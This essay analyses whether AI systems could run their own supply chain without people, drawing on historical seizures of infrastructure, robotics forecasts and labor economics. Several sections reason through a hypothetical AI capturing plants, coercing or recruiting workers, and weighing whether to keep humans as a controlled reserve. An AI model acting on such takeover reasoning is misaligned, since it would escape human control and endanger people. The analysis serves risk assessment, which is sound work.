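The prediction may be wrong, because having a machine to take apart doesn't teach people how to build its mirrors and lenses, and the fabs might lose much of their output while their new mechanics learned. But anyone who services equipment that others control does face the choice it describes. A supplier who keeps coming keeps its influence, because the owner has little need for a substitute. If the supplier leaves for good, it loses that influence once the owner finds another way to keep the equipment running.

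### What decided the outcomes

| | How hard the skill was to find | How soon substitutes arrived | What coercion achieved | Outside supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr, 1923 | Common, but needed in tens of thousands | Over several months | Removed resisters, got little work from them | France had its own railwaymen, and Berlin paid the strikers |
| Suez, 1956 | Partly shared with other ships' officers | Within weeks | Egypt threatened prison, then let people leave | Ships kept coming until the war |
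| US controllers, 1981 | Scarce, but supervisors and the military had it | At once, for a reduced service | Dismissal did not bring most of them back | Airlines and their pilots kept flying |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Scarce, but Russia runs the same reactor type | Over about two years | Kept enough staff at work to cool the fuel | Fighting has repeatedly cut the power line |
| Captured chip fab | Very scarce | Unknown | Unknown | Would probably stop |

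The number of people a captor had to replace mattered as much as their skill. A ship's pilot in 1956 was harder to train than an ordinary railway worker, but Egypt needed only a couple of hundred pilots, while the French needed tens of thousands of railway workers. A rare skill protects its holders best when the captor needs many people who have it, or when only one organization has it, as with some lithography parts.

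Preparation made a large difference. Egypt had seven weeks between taking the canal and losing its foreign pilots, and it used that time to recruit replacements. The US government had planned for a controllers' strike well before August 1981. The French arrived in the Ruhr assuming that Germans would keep working, and service was poor for months. Emerson's theory of power and dependence fits all three cases. The operators who did worst had given their opponents time to prepare to work without them.

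Coercion worked best where refusing to work would have hurt the workers or people close to them. Under coercion, staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant kept the fuel cool, since any lapse would have threatened them first. Coercion worked much worse where the job depended on goodwill, because a soldier can't easily tell whether a slow railway signalman is being careful or stalling. In a chip factory, a small undetected change to a process could ruin wafers for weeks.

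Captors also depended on people and supplies outside the asset they had seized, which left them open to pressure from whoever controlled those. The French railway administration outlasted the German mark, but France also ran short of money and had to accept terms from its allies. Russia holds every building at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant but still needs Ukraine's consent to repair the power line.

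These cases probably make capture look easier than it is, because governments tend to seize things they expect to be able to run. If Pham and Scholten are right, the fact that no advanced fab has been captured may itself be a sign of how much fabs depend on their suppliers.

### The human substitutes that an AI might lack

All of these captors replaced the operators with other people. France had a national railway to draw on, Egypt hired pilots from half a dozen countries, the United States called in the air force, and Russia sent Rosatom engineers. None had to invent a machine that could do the work. An AI agent that captured a power plant without human allies or capable robots would be in a weaker position than the French in January 1923, who at least had 3,500 railwaymen.

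An agent might have human allies, though. It could hire strangers through companies or serve a government that ordered its citizens to do the work. The historical cases would then apply fairly directly, and they suggest that it would find people to run the infrastructure. Engineers from elsewhere came to run Zaporizhzhia during a war, and Greek pilots stayed at Suez when their colleagues left. Operators would need an unusual degree of agreement across countries and employers to stop an AI by refusing to work.

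Machines could also replace workers more suddenly. The French had to recruit and train each railwayman separately, so their service improved gradually and the Germans could see it happening. Once a robot could do a signalman's job reliably, every robot of the same model could receive the same software within a day, and only the number of robots would limit how many signalmen they could replace. Resistance might keep working until robots could do the job reliably, then fail almost at once.

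The Ruhr strikers also had a government that paid their wages for eight months, and the pilots who left Suez had homes and employers to go to. If an AI controlled one plant in an otherwise free country, the plant's operators could expect similar help. If the AI also controlled the banks and the food supply, they would have to resist without pay. The Ruhr miners did not hold out long in 1923 once their money became worthless.

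## What it would take for AI to run its own supply chain

To operate without people, an AI would need machines that could do every job in its supply chain, from the quartz mine to the data center. A robot that could do a railway signalman's job would end only the signalman's leverage over the railway. An AI with machines for every job would meet the standard of self-sufficiency that Cotra set in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, and could keep copying itself indefinitely with no people alive.

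### What self-sufficiency demands

To keep running on hardware like today's, AI systems would have to operate swarms of robots that repaired power lines, cooling systems and the buildings around the chips, and they would have to replace whatever wore out. At first they could grow easily by making their own code more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need new mines, chip factories, data centers and power plants. Over longer periods, they would also have to adapt to shrinking sources of raw materials, heat and pollution from their own industry, and geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the sun) that could damage their power grids. Cotra thinks coping with all this would take scientific discoveries far beyond what people have made.

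The definition counts only machines that are already in place, so ability alone would not be enough. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could take over suppliers that moved too slowly.

In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into stages by asking how much a sector's output would fall if people stopped working in it. Farm output would still fall by 100 percent, because tractors need people to run them. She calls the point at which machines alone can first produce anything "adequacy". At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, just as a team of humans and chess engines would get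 better results today without the humans. She applies the stages to "AI production", meaning everything that goes into making and running AI systems.

An AI can reach adequacy without being self-sufficient, because its machines may not produce enough to replace what breaks. Suppose an AI has 100 chips and 9 fail in a year, roughly the rate in Meta's training run. If its robots can make 5 new chips a year without help, it has reached adequacy, but its stock still shrinks by 4 that year. The stock grows only if the robots make more than 9.

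*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), an earlier attempt to list the requirements, gave a much longer timeline. It identified 21 technologies that AI would need, including self-repair, spare parts and a lasting energy supply, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century with the technology of the time, though human help could bring it much closer. The estimate came from asking chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology on a five-point scale, so it reflects what people had written about those technologies. That is weak evidence of how fast engineers will make progress.

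### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thought in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee disagreed in the magazine Asterisk in June, putting the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with a person's physical abilities and the 100 million or billion affordable ones that would replace people. He bases this on how slowly robots have spread outside factories. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspected that thin margins and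 the work of repairing the robots were to blame, though he wasn't sure. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company still needs years to build cars and win regulators' approval.

Cotra assumes in her ten-year forecast that companies automate factories and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much better at learning unfamiliar work. She also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades. Nobody can say how soon such machines might be invented, which is partly why the two forecasts differ.

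Cotra and Lee agree that the humanoid robots on sale are not very useful, but they disagree about whether hardware or software is the main problem. Lee points to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force, and notes that robots dance more easily than they pick up fragile things. Cotra thinks software is the bigger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful, but if Lee is right, somebody would have to build new robots first.

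#### Durability and the last 1 percent

Lee gives durability as much weight as hands. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

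A population model shows why durability matters so much. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, include both the rate at which robots help to build more robots and the rate at which robots retire. Robot-built production feeds on itself only above a certain threshold. In a simplified version, if each robot does enough work to build r new robots a year and lasts L years, the population can sustain its own growth only if

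r × L > 1.

A robot that contributes 0.4 of a new robot a year and lasts two years leaves 0.8 successors, so the population shrinks unless people build more. If it lasts three years, it leaves 1.2 and the population grows. Doubling a robot's working life increases the number of successors as much as doubling its productivity.

The two also expect automation to take different forms. Lee thinks that for most tasks, a simple machine bolted to the floor, with a person to bring it parts and repair it, will remain cheaper than a humanoid robot. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and pay someone to do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Lee counters with the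 example of Waymo, whose software already handled 99 percent of cases ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

#### Know-how and profit

Lee's doubts about tacit knowledge in chip fabs apply to many other trades, and some developers have started to collect what tradespeople know. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that one lab repairs plumbing, heating and wiring for free so that wearable sensors can record the work and help train robots. This supports Cotra's view that developers will pay for such knowledge. But chipmaking knowledge may be harder to collect than plumbing knowledge, because every city has plumbers, while the few people who can fix a particular chipmaking tool work for companies that guard what they know.

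Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a TSMC fab would be far more profitable than automating lunch deliveries. Lee was not sure. The company would save thousands of salaries, but he doubted that the fab would make chips dramatically faster. Cotra replied that most of the gain would come from building more fabs, since TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but thought that a shortage of expertise, more than a shortage of workers, might limit how many could be built.

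Collier also asked who would automate the thousands of upstream suppliers, where the incentive is weaker. Cotra again pointed to general-purpose robotics. A firm that makes pump seals would not need to develop its own robot if it could rent one that learned the job. That answer depends on such robots existing, so the argument about profit depends on the earlier argument about hands and brains.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

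Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers the economy as a whole in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and asks how fast physical production could then grow with no other new technology.

The method uses input-output tables. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy from one another, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into the tables. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, records the electricity, ore and machining it uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and in 1945 used it to project the country's steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced human labor with robots and chips. He then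 calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it used its output to build more of itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machines in a one-product economy make 100 units a year. They use up 40 as materials and 10 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves 50. If those 50 are enough to build a second set of machines as large as the first, output doubles in a year. If people consume half of the 50, output grows by half each year and takes about 20 months to double. A real economy cannot do this today, because a second factory is no use without workers.

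Using the real tables, Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years counting construction time. Robots and chips are a small part of the total, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. If a $30,000 robot can work around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Lee's worry about repairs is relevant to that last figure because a robot that broke down once a week would do about $5,000 worth of work between breakdowns. If each repair cost more than that, its owner would lose money even before counting the price of the robot.

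The transition would be much slower in its first years than later, because few autonomous robots exist and the tools for making them are scarce. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the boom, so an AI trying to replace human labor this way might need more of it at first.

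#### Which tasks need hands

In July 2026 Binder also worked out which jobs a self-reproducing industrial economy would have to automate. He excluded waiters, teachers and doctors, because machines can build more machines without them. He then used O*NET, a US occupational database, to break the remaining jobs down into activities, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it.

| Kind of task | Share of labor | What could take it over |
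|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible for a remote worker | More than half | Software, where anything is needed |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and an AI that sends the control signals |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work | 33% | Robots |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit robots. Another 32 percent is outdoors. The remaining 18 percent, or about 6 percent of all the labor, is installation, maintenance and repair. These jobs are among the hardest to automate, because breakdowns differ and technicians often work in cramped spaces. Binder guesses that a few percent of all the work is beyond today's machines, especially jobs done by feel and out of sight, and the handling of floppy things such as cables.

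The shares depend on Binder's judgment of what machines could do, and he did not test the harder tasks one by one. They also measure the labor a task takes rather than how much depends on it. Reconnecting a failed power cable may take a tiny fraction of a data center's labor hours, but the building may be unable to run until it is done.

That difference matters for Binder's reply to people who think some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the same workforce could support 20 times as much production. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in a little over four years, and Binder expects somebody to have worked out how to automate the rest by then. This is a good argument about growth while people are present. But if everyone died while the twentieth task still needed a person, the other nineteen might soon stop too. The last few percent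 of tasks could therefore be fatal to an AI with no people left, even if they hardly mattered to an investor. Binder and Lee thus disagree less than they seem to, since Lee also expects machines to do nearly all of many jobs.

### Whether AI that can do remote work could also run robots

Binder's forecast holds only if AI that can do any remote job can also control robots. He reasons that doing every remote job already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and continual learning, and that a system with those skills could learn to run machinery if someone connected it. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a surgical system that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. Since a person can do such delicate work with existing hardware, Binder concludes that robots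 mainly lack a good enough controller.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks such a controller is much further off. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which the leading humanoid companies largely leave out of their robots' training. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

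Brooks's deeper point is that nobody has a way to record, store or replay touch comparable to what exists for speech, images and text. AI learned to handle those three from huge collections of recordings, after engineers had spent decades working out how to record each in a form that kept what people need. Tesla and Figure, which make humanoids, have said they will train robots largely on video of people working, and Brooks expects this to fail. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

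If Brooks is right, an AI could do every remote job and still be clumsy, because remote work teaches it little about touch. The surgeon who peels the egg by remote control knows roughly how a membrane will give from handling objects since infancy, but an AI trained on text and video might not.

The match experiment also partly supports Binder, since the woman did light the match. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for all 168 hours of the week would do as much as a person does in 42. One of Brooks's readers made a similar point about Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and falls short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that picking the right object out of a bag without looking requires a sense of touch.

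Results since then have been mixed. Brooks cited fifteen tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had set for humanoid robots, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, showed robots doing most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set a harder list, which no robot had completed by July 2026. Physical Intelligence's demonstrations suggest that vision can compensate for a lack of touch better than Brooks expected, though a robot that does a task once on video may not do it reliably.

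Binder would avoid much of the problem by redesigning the work. A robot does not need to grip a welding torch if someone mounts the torch on its arm, and equipment can have self-aligning connectors. Brooks's objection applies most strongly to robots that must take over human jobs in unchanged workplaces, which is what humanoid companies promise. An AI with years to rebuild its plants could design around its robots' poor sense of touch, but one that had just lost its human operators would have to work with valves and cable connectors made for human fingers.

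### Robots in 2026

Makers are producing rapidly growing numbers of humanoid robots, but market researchers disagree about how many. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects three counts for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports another, which the market research firm IDC published in October. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports the highest count, from the head of a Chinese industry body, who said that China accounted for 97 percent of the world's total.

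| Source of the count | Coverage | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | China | More than 40,000 |

The counts may differ partly because they are based on different definitions of "humanoid". They differ even for a single company. IDC credits the largest maker, AgiBot, with just over 8,600 robots, while AgiBot says it shipped 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But all the counts show fast growth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated that makers produced only about 16,000 humanoids in all of 2025, which is lower than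 even the lowest count for six months of 2026.

Few of these robots do work that an AI would need for its own upkeep. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. In autumn 2026, more than 300 AgiBot robots were entertaining visitors at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, and 100 were guiding shoppers in ASDA stores. A wheeled AgiBot model inspects tablets on a production line in Nanchang, also in China, which is closer to useful factory labor but still much simpler than repairing a transformer in the rain.

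The supply of parts would limit any sudden expansion in humanoid robot production. Most humanoids need 20 to 40 reducers, which are precision gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate that even if every suitable reducer went into a humanoid, the world's supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They estimate that if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

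Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. This estimate assumes that people do the work, though robots might take over some of it later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also assumes that people would make the first capable robots, and therefore expects growth to start gradually.

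IDC forecasts that robot shipments will pass 750,000 in 2030. That would be about 15 times the 2026 total if the second half of 2026 matched the first, or roughly one doubling a year. If annual output kept doubling after 2030, makers would have built a total of 100 million robots during 2037, ignoring any that wore out. That pace would allow a date not much later than Cotra's. Whether the robots could do the work, and for how long, would then matter more than their number.

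Cotra and Lee largely agree about which evidence to watch. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good, because cheap, reliable machines with poor hands could still do most tasks if people fitted bigger knobs to the equipment. The 2026 figures are therefore some evidence against his view. But he also wants to see lower costs and easier repairs, and shipment counts don't measure how long the robots last.

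### People working to an AI's instructions

Until robots are good enough, an AI could provide the expertise while people do the physical work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described this arrangement to Rodriguez in September 2025 and called a person coached by an AI a "moist robot". He expects superintelligent systems to begin by paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. Some would convert car plants to robot production, since cars and robots use similar parts, and growth would speed up once robots did most of the work.

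*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI-directed labor might raise physical output about tenfold. More productive individual workers would double output, better-run organizations would triple it, and a larger manual workforce would double it again. The essay calls these figures uncertain, and nobody has tried AI-directed labor on anything like this scale.

AI-directed labor would weaken specialists, but it would also give the AI a reason to employ more people. An AI could tell a beginner through an earpiece where a weld should go, but it could not steady the beginner's hand. Lee thinks that if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do.

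A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for errands such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop front. In December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, but this does not show that AI agents hire many people.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited the tasks shown on the site on 31 May 2026, along with the single listing on a rival site. Of 779 genuine tasks, 676 came from accounts labeled as human and 72 from accounts labeled as an AI agent or a bot. Those 72 came from 20 account names, and a person may have set up or supervised any of them. Slightly under half of all the tasks involved doing something in the physical world, and more than half had already been cancelled. The audit covered advertisements, so it does not show how many people did the work or got paid. AI agents can evidently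 recruit people for odd jobs, but the audit provides no evidence that they recruit people to run infrastructure.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She and Lee disagree about whether robots could eventually cut that to thousands.

The number of workers an AI needs affects how it could get them. At $100,000 a year each, 30 million workers would cost $3 trillion a year, and keeping that many people at work would probably take an economy that most of them accepted. A thousand workers would cost $100 million. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI that wanted to take over could rely on a few people who were coerced or glad to help.

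A falling number could also weaken the protection for everyone else. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves would not survive the next failure if no people were left to repair them. With a 2 percent chance of failure in each AI generation, and 25 AI generations to one human generation, the chance of such a failure within one human generation is at least

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%.

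Once AI systems can repair themselves well enough to keep growing, that danger no longer protects people. A smaller human population then does less of the repair work, so the systems' own repairs matter more. This weakens selection for systems that help people, and the human population declines further.

Nobody has measured how many people AI needs. Cotra would like someone to record what people and robots do at each step of the whole chain of production, and to repeat this as automation spreads. She suggested starting by finding out how automated TSMC and the power industry already are.

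Anyone counting the people this supply chain needs would have to decide where the chain ends. Collier doubted that anyone could separate the industries behind chips and energy from the rest of the economy, and shared equipment makes the count harder still. If a data center uses 5 percent of a power plant's output, the plant would still need more than 5 percent of its staff if its other customers disappeared. The chain also employs more people than the minimum needed to keep it going, since some jobs exist only to serve human customers, meet regulations or make the work safer. A company could start by listing the jobs at one of its own plants that still need a person and finding out how long the plant runs when nobody does them.

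## Whether human workers would be kept once they could be replaced

Once machines can do every job in a plant, whoever runs it can dismiss the workers but does not have to. Companies today keep some workers whom machines could replace, because people cost less, provide a useful backup, or are required by law or contract. An AI agent running the plant might keep human operators for the same reasons.

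### Whether people could remain the cheaper choice

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a producer who is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. Suppose a robot and a person can both inspect pumps and make spare parts.

| | Inspections per hour | Parts per hour | Parts given up for each inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | ½ |

The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up two parts for every inspection, while the person gives up only half a part. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in inspection, which means giving up less other work to do it. If the plant needs 16 inspections in an eight-hour day, the robot can do them in four hours and make 32 parts in the other four. If the person does the inspections, the robot can make 64 parts, so the person's day is worth 32 parts to the plant. Working alone, the person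 could make only 8 parts in that time, so both sides gain from any wage worth between 8 and 32 parts.

The economics writer Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the AI as the engineer and the person as the doctor produces $2,200 in total, whereas using the AI as the doctor produces $1,000 plus whatever the person can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is less than $200.

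The argument depends on a limit on AI that does not apply to people. Smith pointed to computing power, which human brains don't use. Some readers objected that computing power would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that a richer society would find more uses for AI, so using it for one task would always mean giving up another. He thought people might earn more over time, because customers in a very rich society would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

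In May 2026 the economics website Econlib published an article with a physical argument that computing power will stay scarce. Its estimate that density could improve 140-fold comes from dividing the distance between transistor gates on today's chips, about 48 nanometers, by the width of the smallest possible gate, about 0.34 nanometers. That is a ratio of lengths, so a flat chip whose features shrank that much in both directions would hold about 20,000 times as many transistors. Companies can also build more chips of the present size. The article is more convincing on its other point, that computing won't become free because people use more of it as it gets cheaper.

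### Whether the wage would be enough to live on

Comparative advantage shows who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If food and housing cost 10 parts a day, the person in the example can live on a wage of 20. But suppose machines make parts plentiful while the supply of farmland stays the same, and the price of food and housing rises to 40 parts. The plant still gains by hiring the person at any wage up to 32 parts, but nobody can live on that. An AI agent that had to support its own workers would lose at least 8 parts a day on each one, and would do better to let the robot inspect the pumps.

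Something similar happened to horses after the car arrived. They were still better at pulling than at anything else, but Smith notes that they took up urban land and human time that had become more valuable in other uses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

Smith accepts that people could meet the same fate if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food. Energy use in the United States, for all purposes, averages roughly 9 kilowatts per person. Ignoring conversion losses, that would run about a dozen AI accelerators at 700 watts each. To be worth keeping at that standard of living, a worker would have to do more for an AI agent than a dozen accelerators could. A person living on bare necessities uses much less energy, so the agent would have a reason to keep its workers poor.

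When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he said it could be read as a case for limiting data centers, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. He also doubts that energy will be the main constraint, because turning it into computing power is so expensive. The cost of a chip fab doubles every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. But AI that could build fabs without people might lower that cost, and a limit on data centers works only if a government can enforce it.

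Ricardo's reasoning also assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. A much stronger side may gain more by taking the other's land than by buying what grows on it.

### A ceiling on the value of human work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI, given enough of it, can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary.

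Restrepo explains why people would not keep some of the bottleneck jobs to themselves, although Ricardo's example might suggest they would. If only people inspected pumps, the number of inspections would stay fixed while everything else grew. A plant that expanded from one robot to 1,000 might need 16,000 inspections a day, and one person would still do only 16. The plant would have to put robots on inspection too, even though the person kept the comparative advantage.

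Once machines do at least some of every bottleneck job, people and machines no longer multiply each other's output. Their contributions simply add up. If people have no supplementary jobs to themselves,

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one more unit of computing power. A worker whose most demanding task would take h units to replace earns A × h. People who do supplementary work that no machine does earn less than that ceiling, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

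Labor's share of income is then at most H / (Q + H), which falls toward zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, 8 billion brains equal roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second, so computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times before labor's maximum share fell to half. Another ten doublings would cut it to about 0.1 percent. The decline would come sooner if an AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

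The wage itself does not fall to zero, and it may rise. In a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, better technology makes computing power more valuable, which raises the wage, though the wage grows more slowly than total output. This partly supports Smith's hope that pay will rise.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would not drop below their level before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the proof, some workers leave to set up a zone without AI, where they produce as much as they used to. Their work must already be worth at least that much in an efficient economy, because otherwise total output would rise if they left. But the zone would need land and energy, and the proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for them. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help to expand the supply and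 people own the land and would collect the higher rents. People would not receive those rents if an AI had captured the land.

The change in human labor from multiplying output to adding to it matters more for an AI agent's dependence on operators than the wage does. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the later economy "we would not be missed". An agent would then have about as much reason to keep its workers as a company has to keep a slightly cheaper supplier. The model also leaves out some drawbacks of having people on site, such as the need for safety equipment and supervision and the risk of sabotage, which would reduce even that small advantage. Much supplementary work, such as live music, exists to please human customers, and an AI agent with no interest in it would have no reason to pay for it.

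### People as a reserve after a disaster

People might still be worth keeping as a backup, like the caretakers in *Living with AGI*, because they might survive a disaster that stopped the machines. The essay's pseudonymous author, A. Nobody, considers this the only realistic way people might survive a superintelligent AI, but does not expect it to happen and thinks the AI could almost certainly build a better backup.

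One obstacle is that the caretakers might themselves destroy the AI. Let q be the chance, in any year, of a disaster that the AI would survive only with their help, and let r be the chance that they revolt and destroy it. Even if their upkeep cost nothing, keeping them would make the AI safer only if

q > r.

If going without human workers carries a 1 in 100,000 risk for the AI (q) and keeping them carries a 1 in 50,000 risk (r), the AI is safer without them. The writer A. Nobody thinks a ruthless AI might refuse to accept even a negligible risk of revolt.

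The writer A. Nobody expects the AI to keep as few people as possible but gives no number. The number would depend on the work. Suppose 1,000 sites each needed a crew of 20 to close circuit breakers, install stored spares and restart the machines. That makes 20,000 workers, or perhaps 100,000 people once children, the elderly, farmers, doctors and teachers are included, which is about one in 80,000 of the people now alive. If one crew could travel between sites, the minimum might depend on genetics instead. A rule of thumb in conservation biology is that preserving genetic variety takes an effective breeding population of at least 500, which usually means a few thousand individuals. But if the disaster also destroyed the chip fabs and the spares, the survivors would have to rebuild an industry, and Lee's guess of tens of millions would be closer to the number needed.

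The reserve workers would also have to survive the disaster. If machines grew and delivered all the food, a disaster that stopped the machines would starve the workers within weeks. They would need their own farms, tools and stores, and they would have to keep practising their skills. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an attack might disable satellite navigation. But people who can feed themselves and restart power stations can also hold out against an AI, so the reserve would become more dangerous to the AI as it became more useful.

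According to A. Nobody, the AI would keep its caretakers comfortable, because contented people have less reason to rebel, and would raise them so that they could not imagine any other life. It would also decide who could have children, which A. Nobody considers the most likely cause of unrest. A reader pointed out that people trained to obey completely might lose the ability to improvise, which was the reason for keeping them. The reader suggested keeping several separate groups with different degrees of freedom, so that the AI could not lose all of them in one uprising.

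The reader also proposed replacing the caretakers with sealed, highly redundant machines. An AI could test such machines against storms and power failures, but not against a fault that nobody had thought of. Because of that doubt, it might keep a small reserve of people long after they had stopped being useful for anything else.

### Rules that require human operators

Some jobs are safe from automation today because the law requires a person to do them. In July 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by ordering nuclear plants to keep a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift. A plant with one running reactor needs at least four, and one of them must stay at the controls. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) lists violations that lasted only seconds. At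 the Robinson plant in April 1994, all the operators left the controls for 5 to 10 seconds. At Hope Creek that September, a supervisor stepped into the next room for about 18 seconds.

The rule still covers existing plants, but developers of new ones have had an alternative, Part 53, since 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. Part 53 sets no fixed minimum number of operators. The law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that a plant can justify its own number by analysis, which would require an exemption under the older rules. If a reactor's design keeps it safe in an accident without human action, its operators no longer need individual licenses and can work under a general one, according to Perkins Coie, another law firm.

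Part 53 still requires nuclear plants to have human staff. Under the regulation, published in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the NRC must approve each plant's staffing plan. Operators must continuously monitor a fueled reactor and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are. They must also be able to consult an engineering expert who has a degree or professional license and knows the plant.

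In May 2026 the NRC proposed looser rules for very small reactors in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version. According to the NRC's summary, developers could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The change threatens few current jobs, because no commercial microreactor was running anywhere when the draft appeared, according to SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era*. But it shows how a rule that protects operators' jobs can end. The NRC required operators because they made reactors safer, and it has less reason to require them when a design is safe without them.

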